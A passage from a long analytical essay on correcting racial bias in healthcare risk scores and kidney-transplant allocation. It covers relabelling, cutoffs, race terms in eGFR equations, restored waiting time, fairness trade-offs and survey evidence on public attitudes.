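Neither approach does much for sick people with nearly empty records, who can rank so low under any method that a modest expansion never reaches them. They need outreach that doesn't rely on the score to find them. If a programme works no better than Camden's did, adding places will not prevent many hospital stays.

Lotteries are useful near the cutoff, where patients on either side may differ by less than the model's error. A random draw among everyone in that range avoids ranking patients whom the score can't separate. It also produces a control group, as UCLA's trial does. A lottery could settle cases that depend on the choice of label, too. Using the label mixtures that Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested, a health system could enrol the patients who qualify under every mixture, then draw lots for the remaining places among those who qualify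 under only some.

A lottery would not have corrected the cost score's racial bias. Black patients made up a larger share of the top 3% of scores than of the whole sample, so including lower-scoring patients in the draw would probably have given Black patients slightly fewer places.

### The race term in the kidney equations

Kidney transplantation is a rare case in which policymakers changed a feature, saw that earlier harm remained, and then changed the allocation rule too. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. Older equations also used race, and one common version multiplied every Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

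That multiplier mattered because patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls to 20, even if they have not begun dialysis. Black patients listed before dialysis were therefore credited with less waiting time, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. A Black patient with an estimate of 20 would have had an estimate of 17.3 without the multiplier (20 / 1.159). If that patient's kidney function was falling by 2 units a year, the multiplier delayed the start of their waiting time by about 16 months.

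*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The common estimates of kidney function matched direct measurements poorly, and estimates without the race term fell below 20 sooner than estimates with it.

On 27 July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, barred transplant programmes from using kidney function equations with a race term. The effect on calibration depends on how the term is removed. Deleting the multiplier from the old equation probably makes Black patients' kidney function look worse than it is. If Black patients do have better measured function at the same creatinine level, the averaging formula for race-unaware models implies that an equation refitted without race will somewhat underestimate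 their function and somewhat overestimate other patients'. Adding a second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, reduces the dependence on creatinine that causes these errors.

### Giving the waiting time back

The 2022 rule applied to new registrations. It did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started too late, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out. From 5 January 2023, the OPTN therefore required every kidney programme to review its whole list within a year, look for evidence that Black candidates would have qualified earlier without the race term, and apply to have the lost time restored. Programmes must still do this for new candidates. The OPTN removed race from the equation but uses it to decide whose waiting time to correct. Only people registered as Black or African American are eligible, according to Poff (2025) in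 *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing for the OPTN's board.

In the first six months, more than 6,100 candidates regained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023) by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that has administered the system. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a total of 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years each.

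Those later totals come from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy began among 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, as did the rate for everyone else, so the decline is not a sign that the policy's effect was wearing off.

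Restoring one person's waiting time moves others down the queue, so somebody should in principle have lost out. The study found no significant change for other candidates (an increase of 0.6 per 1,000). If the number of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a drop of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others, because there were more than twice as many of them. A loss that small is easy to miss in data like these, particularly if the supply of kidneys changes at the same time. The design also can't rule out that something else affected Black candidates' transplant rates in early 2023.

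Many eligible patients did not receive a correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 Black patients who were eligible for one at a single hospital. By April 2024, 109 of them had received a correction, with gains from one month to 21 years. Another 104 had no laboratory results on file to prove when they would have qualified. The correction came too late for others, because 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

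Missing results are another case of the under-recording problem. A patient who saw a kidney specialist every few months can document the exact date, while one who first reached a hospital when their kidneys failed usually can't, and may have lost just as much time. Since September 2025, OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) has required each programme to write down which sources it searches for old results and to tell candidates what it found. This should catch careless searches, but it won't help someone who never had the test.

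Care management has no waiting time to restore, but a health system that replaces a cost score could do something similar. It could run the new model on the last few years of records and start by contacting the people who would have qualified. Some will have recovered or died, and the programme may no longer be useful for others, so this makes most sense as a way to find people who still need help.

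### Lawsuits over the old term and the new policy

Patients have sued over the time they lost. Robinson (2024), in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*, cites a Reuters count of at least ten lawsuits against UNOS. Caulder (2026), in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's claim under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. That same month, another federal judge was considering whether a case against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital could proceed as a class action for patients nationwide, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

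Pressure has also come from opponents of using race to help Black patients. In July 2025 America First Legal, a conservative group, sued federal health agencies for records on what it alleged were plans to prioritise transplants by race, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* (2025). In 2026 the agency that runs Medicare issued a rule stating that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule concerns a payment scheme for transplant hospitals, not the OPTN policy that restores waiting time. *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Federalist, quotes the rule and presents it as the end of race-based allocation.

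## The three corrections applied to the same patients

Changing the label, the features or the allocation rule can lead a programme to admit the same patients or quite different ones. An invented example shows when each happens. Groups A and B have 100 patients each and are equally sick. In each group, 10 patients have six chronic conditions, 10 have five, 10 have four and 70 have one.

A care management programme has 40 places. It covers the most illness by taking everyone with five or six conditions, which means 20 patients from each group:

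20 × 6 + 20 × 5 = 220 conditions

The example assumes that patients have the same conditions next year as this year, and that a model predicts its label as well as its features allow. Any shortfall from 220 therefore comes from the label, the features or the rule, not from random error. The example also counts every condition equally and assumes that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. The care management trials give reason to doubt that last assumption.

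### Case 1: everyone in group B costs less

Suppose care costs $5,000 a year per condition in group A and $3,500 in group B. The cost model has detailed data on past spending, so it predicts each patient's bill exactly.

| Conditions | Cost of an A patient | Cost of a B patient |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $17,500 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $3,500 |

The 40 most expensive patients are the 30 A patients with four or more conditions and the 10 B patients with six. Together they have 210 conditions. That is less than 5% below the best possible total, but group B has lost half its places. Ten B patients with five conditions miss out while ten A patients with four get in. This one-condition difference is about the same as the difference at the upper cutoff in the 2019 audit.

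| Method | A patients | B patients | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by cost | 30 | 10 | 210 |
| Change the label to conditions | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| Keep the cost score, with cutoffs of $25,000 for A and $17,500 for B | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| Predict cost from diagnoses alone | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| Predict cost from diagnoses and group | 30 | 10 | 210 |

The model that uses only diagnoses can't distinguish A patients from B patients, so it predicts the average of the two prices, $4,250 per condition, for everyone. Its forecasts are off by $750 per condition for every patient, but it ranks patients perfectly by need. Adding the group as a feature lets the model learn both prices. Its cost forecasts become exact again, but the ten B patients with five conditions lose their places again.

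The three corrections are equivalent here because the cost score already ranks patients correctly within each group and is wrong only in comparing the groups. In such cases, a health system can choose whichever correction is easiest. Moving the cutoffs is probably easiest for one that has bought a finished score, but it needs to know how sick people just below the current cutoff are. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that raising the favoured group's cutoff avoids this problem, since it concerns only people who already qualify. If the number of places is fixed, though, the health system has to move both groups' cutoffs.

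Applying two of these corrections together can do harm. Suppose the developer changes the label to conditions, but the health system continues to set B's cutoff at 70% of A's. To fill 40 places, it might use cutoffs of 5.5 conditions for A and 3.85 for B. That admits 10 A patients with six conditions and 30 B patients with four or more, and coverage falls back to 210. This reverses the original error, because ten A patients with five conditions now lose out to ten B patients with four.

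#### How large does the gap have to be?

The 30% price gap is larger than most real ones. The $1,801 shortfall in the 2019 audit was roughly 18% of what equally sick White patients would have cost. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* found that, among adults on Medicaid, Black enrollees cost $620 (12%) less a year than White enrollees of similar age and sex. Adjusting for health reduced the difference to $413.

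In the example, a gap of less than 20% would do no damage, because a B patient with five conditions would still cost more than an A patient with four, who costs $20,000. This result comes from using whole conditions at fixed prices. Real patients' costs are spread out, so even a small gap moves some people across the cutoff.

The results of ranking by cost also depend on the number of places. With 20 places, group A would get all of them. With 60, there would be no mistakes, because everyone with four or more conditions would get in.

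#### A theorem about even gaps

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a related result for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the records list some sick members of group B as healthy, and each sick member of the group is equally likely to be mislabeled. If a developer trains a model on these records but requires it to find the same share of the recorded sick patients in each group, the result is still the best rule for the true outcome, under certain conditions.

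The requirement works because an error that affects found and missed patients equally leaves that share unchanged. If a rule finds 80 of 100 sick patients and the records omit 30% of both those it found and those it missed, it appears to find 56 of 70, which is still 80%. The best rule therefore passes the test even on records with this error.

The proof assumes that the groups are equally sick, that the best rule is equally accurate in both and that data are unlimited. Group B also can't be too large. If it makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong for fewer than a quarter of people, the result holds unless all of B's positive labels are wrong.

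According to *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), the most accurate rule that meets this requirement amounts to a separate cutoff for each group. The theorem therefore supports group-specific cutoffs when the gap is even. Fairness penalties brought no benefit in the statin experiments, but that conclusion depended on label errors not differing between groups, so the two results don't conflict.

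### Case 2: only half of group B costs less

Now suppose that, at every level of illness, half of group B has good access to care and costs $5,000 per condition, like group A. The other half has poor access and costs $2,000. Group B's average is still $3,500, so an auditor who compared only the groups' average costs would see the same gap as in Case 1.

Spending gaps seem to vary within a group. *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults* (Dean, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey of 7,062 people to compare Black and White adults living in similar neighbourhoods, adjusting for health, income and insurance. In the areas with the most high-income White residents, Black adults' care cost $2,145 less a year than White adults'. In the most integrated areas, the difference was $79. The $79 estimate is imprecise (95% interval −$1,187 to $1,345), and neighbourhood is only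 a rough guide to access to care. Still, a single adjustment for all Black patients would probably be too large for some and too small for others.

The table shows who gets a place under three methods. Under a single cutoff, fifteen patients tie at $20,000 for the last ten places, so the figures for that cutoff are averages over a random draw.

| Patients | Available | Cost, one cutoff | Cost, best group cutoffs | Conditions as label |
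|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, six conditions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, five | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, four | 10 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B with good access, six | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B with good access, five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B with good access, four | 5 | 3.3 | 5 | 0 |
| B with poor access, six | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B with poor access, five | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Conditions covered** | | **205** | **215** | **220** |

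Ranking by cost misses every patient with poor access, including five people with six conditions each. With B's cutoff at $17,500, as in Case 1, only 15 B patients qualify, all with good access, and five places stay empty. To reach anyone with poor access, the health system has to lower B's cutoff to $12,000.

Even then, five poor-access patients with five conditions miss out, while five good-access patients with four conditions get in. The health system could lower B's cutoff again, to $10,000, and make room by drawing lots among the A patients with five conditions. Coverage would still be 215, but five of those A patients would miss out. No pair of cutoffs does better, because a B patient who costs $20,000 always ranks above a sicker one who costs $10,000.

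Recalibrating group B's scores has the same limit if the converted value never falls as the score rises. Modenesi and colleagues used such a conversion, isotonic regression, to turn the real cost score into a number of conditions. In this example, it would treat all B patients who cost between $10,000 and $25,000 as having five conditions, and coverage would again average 215. A conversion that could also fall would raise coverage to 220, but only because each cost in the example corresponds to a single level of illness, whereas in real data patients with very different illnesses have the same bills.

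Changing the label selects all 220 patients, and so does the cost model that uses only diagnoses. The average cost across both groups is $4,250 per condition, however many conditions patients have, so that model still ranks patients by illness. Past spending causes the underestimate because it identifies the half of group B with poor access. Among patients with the same diagnoses, past spending is unrelated to need, which is one of the circumstances in which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends leaving a feature out.

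Whether a gap is even therefore depends on the model's inputs. If the model uses only diagnoses and group, it predicts $3,500 per condition for every B patient. It covers 210, and cutoffs of $25,000 and $17,500 would restore 220, as in Case 1. If it also uses past spending, it ranks patients within group B wrongly, and cutoffs can correct only part of the problem. A health system should check the ranking within the group before relying on group-specific cutoffs, for example by comparing the health of patients with good and poor access who have the same score.

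### Case 3: the record leaves out two conditions

In the first two cases the health system knew how many conditions each patient had. Suppose instead that the record of every poor-access patient in group B is missing two conditions, or one if the patient has only one. All other records are complete.

| Actual conditions | Recorded for A and for B with good access | Recorded for B with poor access |
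|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model trained on recorded conditions gives the first 30 places to patients with five or six on record. Twenty patients with four on record then tie for the last ten places. Fifteen of them really have four conditions, and five have six, so they average 4.5. With ties drawn by lot, expected coverage is:

15 × 6 + 15 × 5 + 10 × 4.5 = 210 conditions

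Half of the five sickest poor-access patients can expect to miss out, along with all five who have five conditions.

Adding group-specific cutoffs helps. If the health system admits A patients with at least five recorded conditions and B patients with at least four, it covers 215. It admits the same 40 people as the best cutoffs in Case 2 and leaves out the same five poor-access patients. The cutoff of four makes sense because B patients with four recorded conditions actually have five on average, but the health system could learn that only from outside the record.

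If poor-access patients also cost $2,000 per condition, as in Case 2, changing the label is no longer the better correction. Ranking by cost covers 205 and ranking by the number of recorded conditions covers 210, but keeping the biased cost score and using good data on need to set each group's cutoff covers 215.

#### Better labels need better features

Suppose the health system now tests a random sample of patients directly and trains a model on their actual conditions. The model still has to score everyone else from their existing records. The table assumes a single cutoff.

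| Label | Features | Average conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | Recorded diagnoses | 210 |
| Recorded conditions | Recorded diagnoses and group | 210 |
| Actual conditions | Recorded diagnoses | 212.5 |
| Actual conditions | Recorded diagnoses and group | 215 |
| Actual conditions | Recorded diagnoses and access to care | 220 |

Using the accurate label alone gains only 2.5 conditions, and part of that gain is a coincidence. The only patients with exactly three recorded conditions are poor-access patients who really have five, so the model learns to rank a record of three above a record of four. In real records, patients with the same number of recorded conditions would rarely all come from one group.

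Adding group membership as a feature makes no difference under the faulty label, because a patient's record already predicts that label perfectly. Under the accurate label, it raises coverage to 215, because the model can learn that four recorded conditions mean more illness in group B than in group A. In Case 1, where the label was biased, adding the same feature reduced coverage by ten conditions.

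Only information about the individual patient recovers all 220. Without it, a B patient with four conditions and a complete record looks the same as one with six conditions, two of them missing from the record. If every B patient's record were missing two conditions, the gap would again be the same for all of them, and a cutoff of three recorded conditions for B would be enough.

The example considerably exaggerates both the difference between the groups' records, which it sets at two conditions, and the completeness of other patients' records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the health records of 134,513 US volunteers with the conditions they reported themselves. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it had an average of 2.0 self-reported conditions missing from their records, compared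 with 1.7 for everyone else.

The researchers also tested two ways to correct a model that predicts new cases of type 2 diabetes. The original model found 66.4% of cases among people with no problems accessing care, but only 58.2% among those who had struggled to afford it. Adding an input for whether each person had good access barely helped. Adding patients' self-reported conditions raised the share found in the group that had struggled to afford care to 69.4% and closed most of the gap.

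An access indicator works perfectly in the example because poor access always removes the same number of conditions from the record of anyone sick enough to need a place. In practice, it can show that a record is probably incomplete, but not which illnesses are missing. Patients can often report those illnesses themselves, but the diabetes label came from the same health records, so the test could not include cases that no doctor had diagnosed.

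## What equal treatment requires

The invented cases judged each correction by how much illness the programme covered. People who object to a correction often have another standard in mind, which they usually call equal treatment. In this debate the phrase has at least four meanings:

- *Equal need*: patients who need the programme equally have equal priority for it.
- *Group-blindness*: the model ignores race, sex and any other group membership.
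- *One cutoff*: everyone needs the same score to qualify.
- *Proportional places*: the same share of each group gets a place.

The commercial score in the 2019 audit did not use race, and the hospital applied one cutoff to everyone. But patients with equal need were not treated equally, because Black patients at the cutoff were sicker than White patients there. Places weren't proportional either, though Black patients were overrepresented, making up about 12% of patient-years but 17.7% of the people automatically identified.

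| Correction | Equal need | Group-blindness | One cutoff | Proportional places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict illness instead of cost | Closer, if records are equally complete | Yes | Yes | Only by chance |
| Remove features such as past spending | Closer, if they reflect access more than illness | Yes | Yes | Only by chance |
| Add race to the model | Closer with a sound label, often further away with cost | No | Yes | Only by chance |
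| Set a cutoff for each group | At the margin, if that is the aim | In the model but not the rule | No | If that is the aim |
| Rank by expected benefit | No, if equally sick patients benefit unequally | Yes, unless the model uses race | Yes | Only by chance |
| Add places for everyone | The gap remains | Yes | Yes | Only by chance |

Relabelling does well in this table, but it moved the 2019 hospital further from proportional places, raising the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%. That hospital could not have achieved both equal need and proportional places.

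### Which meanings conflict

Group-blindness and a single cutoff are always compatible, because a score that doesn't use race can be applied with one cutoff for everyone. Either requirement can conflict with equal need.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes risk model that can rank patients in the wrong order because it ignores race. The model uses only age and body mass index (BMI). It gives a 30-year-old Asian person with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, and a 40-year-old White person with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%. With a screening cutoff of 1.5%, only the White person gets a test. But among people like these two, the actual rates are close to 2% and 1.3% respectively. Adding race corrects the order only if the label is accurate. A race-aware model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone underestimated the true risk in every group,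 and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

A single cutoff can treat patients with equal need differently when the same score reflects different levels of need in different groups, as it did at the 97th percentile in the 2019 audit. A single-cutoff rule is also easy to satisfy formally. Adding a fixed number of points to every Black patient's score admits the same people as lowering their cutoff by that number, but only the lower cutoff breaks the rule.

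Giving each group a proportional share of places conflicts with treating equal need equally when one group is sicker. In the diabetes data, 93% of Asian adults and 76% of White adults have a risk above 1.5%. If a health system screened the riskiest 85% of each group instead of everyone above 1.5%, White adults would qualify at a risk of about 1%, and Asian adults only at about 2.5%. An Asian adult with a 2% risk would then go without a test that a White adult with a 1.1% risk received.

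Giving each group a proportional share of places also conflicts with applying one cutoff to everyone, which selected very different proportions of each group in the lung screening example. It conflicts with group-blindness too, because guaranteeing a group its share requires knowing who belongs to it.

### Calibration and equal error rates

"Equal need" can mean more than one thing. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) defines fairness as giving people with comparable clinical need a comparable chance of being correctly prioritised, and links this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. This definition compares people by how sick they really are, and it leads to equal error rates across groups. Calibration within groups requires people with the same score to be equally sick on average, whichever group they belong to. In general, no score can satisfy both requirements.

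A little counting shows why. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, m the share of its ill members whom the programme misses, and v the share of its selected members who are ill. The programme selects p(1 − m) ill people per member of the group, and (1 − v)/v healthy people for each ill one. Dividing the healthy people selected by all the healthy people gives:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

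Suppose two groups have different rates of illness, but a programme finds the same share of the ill in each, and the same share of the people it selects are ill. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy people it selects, then has to differ between the groups. For example, suppose one group of 100 has 20 ill people and another has 10. In each group, the programme finds 60% of the ill, and 60% of the people it selects are ill. It therefore selects 8 of the 80 healthy people in the first group (10%) and 4 of the 90 in the second (4.4%).

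This conflict disappears only if the groups are equally sick or the programme never selects a healthy person. A similar result holds for a calibrated score with many levels, unless the score predicts perfectly. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) credits the original impossibility results to Chouldechova (2017) and to Kleinberg and colleagues (2017).

When a hospital fills places, calibration is usually a better guide than equal error rates, because the hospital has to act on what it can predict. Making error rates equal can shift care from people at higher risk to people at lower risk, as in the lung screening example.

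Calibration alone is a weak guarantee of equal treatment. A model could give every member of a group the group's average score and be perfectly calibrated while identifying none of its sickest members. Unequal error rates can reveal this failure, and fixing it needs better information about the patients more than a different cutoff.

### Judging a rule by its results

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish two ways to defend a fairness rule. One is that the rule is right in itself, for example because nobody should decide a person's care by their race. The other is that the rule improves outcomes, in which case it should be dropped when it makes them worse. Coots and colleagues take this second, consequentialist view. They want designers to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each possible algorithm for the people it affects, and to acknowledge the trade-offs openly.

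The argument that equal rates can harm people in every group is convincing for screening, where there are enough tests for everyone who would benefit. It doesn't fully apply to care management when places are limited, because moving the cutoffs takes places from one group and gives them to another, so one group as a whole may well gain.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues examine scarcity by simulating a city that has $10,000 for free rides to court, where 5,000 White and 5,000 Black people have court dates. Black residents live further away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people to court as possible produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710.

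An even split may be worth losing 20 appearances out of 730, and the researchers say that no single choice is correct. They polled 144 Americans on a similar trade-off, and only 19% chose the option that minimised jail time overall. The most popular option matched the population's racial make-up.

A consequentialist can count how benefits are distributed as part of the outcome, although Coots and colleagues describe the aim as the greatest total benefit. Somebody then has to decide how much the distribution matters. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard and that some scholars reject consequentialism because of it. Their diabetes calculation left out stigma, a harm still to be weighed.

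### Does using race entrench false biology?

Many critics are mainly concerned about stigma. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes racial essentialism as the view that races have a fixed, natural essence that determines their members' genes, bodies and abilities. According to the paper, this view may have led researchers to attribute higher creatinine in Black study participants to race when unmeasured factors could have explained it. *The Case for Health Reparations* gives an example from the 1930s, when researchers used biological race to explain higher rates of breast cancer in Black women. The difference disappeared once later research accounted for socioeconomic status.

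False beliefs about biological differences between races are still common in medicine. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) cites a survey of 222 White medical students and residents in the United States. Among those in their first two years, 40% believed that Black people have thicker skin than White people. *The indispensability of race in medicine* reports that some philosophers, including Naomi Zack and Kwame Anthony Appiah, have proposed giving up racial categories altogether.

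These findings show that false beliefs are widespread, but not that race terms in calculators cause them. The objection also applies to some corrections much more than others. A race term in a kidney equation suggests that Black and White bodies work differently, while a lower cutoff for Black patients, introduced because a cost score understates their need, suggests only that they have had less care. Relabelling avoids the problem because the model doesn't use race.

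A health system could hide a race term from doctors by showing them only the final score. That might limit its effect on doctors' beliefs, but patients may object. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 US adults. It found that 8.3% were uncomfortable with a doctor using race after discussing how and why, but 31.3% were uncomfortable if the doctor used it without asking. Only 8.6% said they had ever been told that their race had played a part in a medical decision.

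### Priority to the worse off

Bioethicists generally treat priority for the worst off as a principle in its own right, alongside maximising benefit and treating people equally, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes. On this view, a given benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off:

value of a place = weight × expected benefit

In the earlier example, a programme would prevent 0.1 hospital stays for a very sick patient and 0.2 for a healthier one. A rule that maximises benefit gives the place to the healthier patient, while a rule that favours the worse off gives it to the sicker one if it weights that patient's benefit more than twice as heavily. If the sicker patient's benefit were small enough, no reasonable weight would justify choosing them, so trials that measure the benefit still matter to people who favour the worse off.

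Choosing the weights is the hard part. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes learning them from the people concerned. The researchers defined six objectives for allocating donor hearts, including survival on the waiting list and the transplant rates of patients from disadvantaged communities and of patients at a biological disadvantage. They then asked stakeholders to trade the objectives off against one another.

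Giving priority to the worse off only partly supports corrections based on race. A lower cutoff for all Black patients would help some who are well off and have good doctors, but it would not help a White patient who is poor and rarely sees a doctor. Income would measure disadvantage more directly, but using it may be less popular. When Diao and colleagues asked people about an algorithm that predicts cancer risk, 39.3% were uncomfortable with it using income and 22.3% with zip code, compared with 8.8% for race. That question was about predicting illness, and people might answer differently if income were a reason to give someone priority.

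### Redress for past exclusion

Early in the twentieth century, about 40% of hospitals in the Southeast excluded Black patients entirely, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is the Path to Racial Health Equity Paved with “Reparations”?*. Supporters of redress argue that this exclusion and the unequal care that followed give Black patients a claim that a rule based only on present need does not satisfy.

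Bram Wispelwey and Michelle Morse, two doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, made a prominent proposal of this kind in 2021. Boston Review, which published their essay *An Antiracist Agenda for Medicine*, summarises it as arguing that colourblind solutions have failed and calling for federal reparations and "real institutional accountability". The essay also proposed "a preferential admission option for Black and Latinx heart failure patients" to the hospital's specialist cardiology service, as quoted in a hostile Campus Reform article, *Harvard-affiliated physicians want to deliver 'preferential care based on race'*. In January 2022, neo-Nazis reacted by marching on the hospital with flyers showing both doctors' photographs, as Ansell, James and De Maio (2022) recount in *A Call for Antiracist Action*.

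A preference like this can be justified in two ways. If doctors have been sending Black patients to the wrong service, it may bring Black and White patients closer to being admitted at equal need. If it is meant as redress, it could put a Black patient ahead of a sicker White patient, who may have had no part in the original wrong. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* takes a position that counts against redress, holding that group membership shouldn't affect what people receive and that a difference between groups needs ethical scrutiny even when it benefits a disadvantaged one.

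Redress is easiest to defend when the institution providing it caused the loss and can measure that loss for each person, as with the kidney waiting time. Past exclusion from hospitals is an injustice, but we can't calculate from it how many points a particular patient should gain. Correcting the 2019 score doesn't require settling this, because the principle of equal need is enough to justify bringing Black and White patients at the cutoff to the same level of illness. Admitting Black patients with three conditions while White patients need four would go further, and would require an argument from redress or from priority to the worse off.

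### Is a new label neutral?

Relabelling can seem to avoid these disputes because the new model does not use race, everyone faces the same cutoff, and the programme reaches sicker patients. A developer might therefore present it as a politically neutral technical repair.

Choosing a label means deciding what counts as need. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, for example, ranks homeless people for housing services. Watson-Daniels and colleagues explain that it adds together a person's predicted probabilities of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits in the following year. This gives a jail booking the same weight as a psychiatric admission. The reasons for weighting them equally may be good, but they are not statistical.

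In the three-label experiment on care management data, changing the label moved the Black share of the top group far more than it moved the costs or illness the group accounted for. If several labels do about equally well by the usual measures, choosing between them is largely a choice about who gets into the program.

A developer can also choose a label because of its effect on group shares. Watson-Daniels and colleagues did this openly when they searched for the mixture that selected the most Black patients, and they call the result a possible "best of both worlds". The finished model doesn't use race, but race influenced the choice of its label. This hardly mattered in the synthetic records they used, since the winning mixture was almost entirely chronic conditions, which were already a good candidate for the label. In other data, the mixture that selects the most Black patients could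 be harder to justify as a label. One test is whether the developer would keep the label if it *lowered* the group's share. If not, the developer is using the label to meet a target for group shares and should defend that target directly.

Some labels are still better than others. A label based on illness identifies who is ill better than one based on cost, regardless of how it changes the racial make-up of the programme. Keeping the cost label would not have been neutral, because it gave priority to people who already received more care.

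### Policy hidden inside a measurement

Coots and colleagues objected to the altered kidney estimates because the changes risked wrong diagnoses. The same objection applies whenever someone changes a measurement to change who gets something. Hiding that choice inside an equation also makes it harder to challenge.

The practical half of this objection applies less to care management scores. A kidney estimate guides diagnosis and treatment as well as transplants, while an enrolment score may have only one use, in which case adjusting it can't cause errors elsewhere. Insurers tend to reuse their models, though, so a score adjusted for enrolment could easily end up in a budget forecast. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one payer told the US government that it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", from care management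 to actuarial work and marketing.

The objection about secrecy is weak when the correction makes the score more accurate. A model trained on illness predicts illness better than one trained on cost, and an auditor can check this against blood tests or later hospital stays. The old score hid a policy, because people read it as a measure of need when it measured spending. If an adjustment fails the auditor's check because it raises a group's scores above its actual need, it is a policy and belongs in the allocation rule, where patients and doctors can see it.

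### Who should decide

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing one fairness measure over another as a policy choice. In practice, the developer often makes that choice by default when choosing the label. Developers know their data best, but they sell one product to many health systems, whose patients have no say in it. Payers have a fair claim to set the budget because they fund the places, but their conflict of interest with patients makes them a poor choice to define need.

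Hospitals have the clinical records needed to check a score and are accountable to the patients it ranks. Some already make these decisions themselves. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, set up working groups to remove race from its calculators, and *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that the system's new kidney equation reclassified one in three Black patients. The paper describes race as an unreliable proxy for genetic difference. That is true, but it doesn't show that each calculator works better without race.

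In *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023), a panel convened by two US health agencies recommends involving patients and communities from the moment a developer defines the problem, which is when the label is chosen. The panel also recommends stating trade-offs explicitly and holding organisations accountable for the results. These principles are sensible, but someone still needs to make the final decision when patients disagree. The hospital is the best candidate, provided that it publishes its label, its cutoff and the effect on each group.

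### What patients and clinicians prefer

Patients disagree about whether doctors should use race. In the survey by Diao and colleagues, 79.8% of adults wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. About 29% of Black respondents and 30% of Hispanic respondents wanted it left out, compared with 17% of both Asian and White respondents. The national majority in favour of using race therefore under-represents the people whom past uses of race have harmed. Medical educators also seem to favour using race. In *Medical educators’ perceptions of race in clinical practice*, 130 of 147 respondents at one university gave reasons why race matters in clinical care.

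In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (2025), Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues asked 1,975 adults to choose between two algorithms. One ignored group membership and was more accurate overall, but made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group. The other was less accurate but had a more equal impact. In healthcare scenarios, 51.9% of choices went to the more equal algorithm. Across healthcare, lending and insurance together, its support was 65% when it was five percentage points less accurate and 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. Democrats chose it more often than Republicans (66% against 33%), and Black respondents more often than White respondents (66% against 54%). Support was almost the same whether the resource was scarce or plentiful, although scarcity changes the ethical problem a good deal.

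In the survey's scenarios, the more equal algorithm is assumed to be less accurate. Changing the 2019 label made the algorithm less accurate only at predicting spending, so people who reject the more equal algorithm in these scenarios might still support relabelling.

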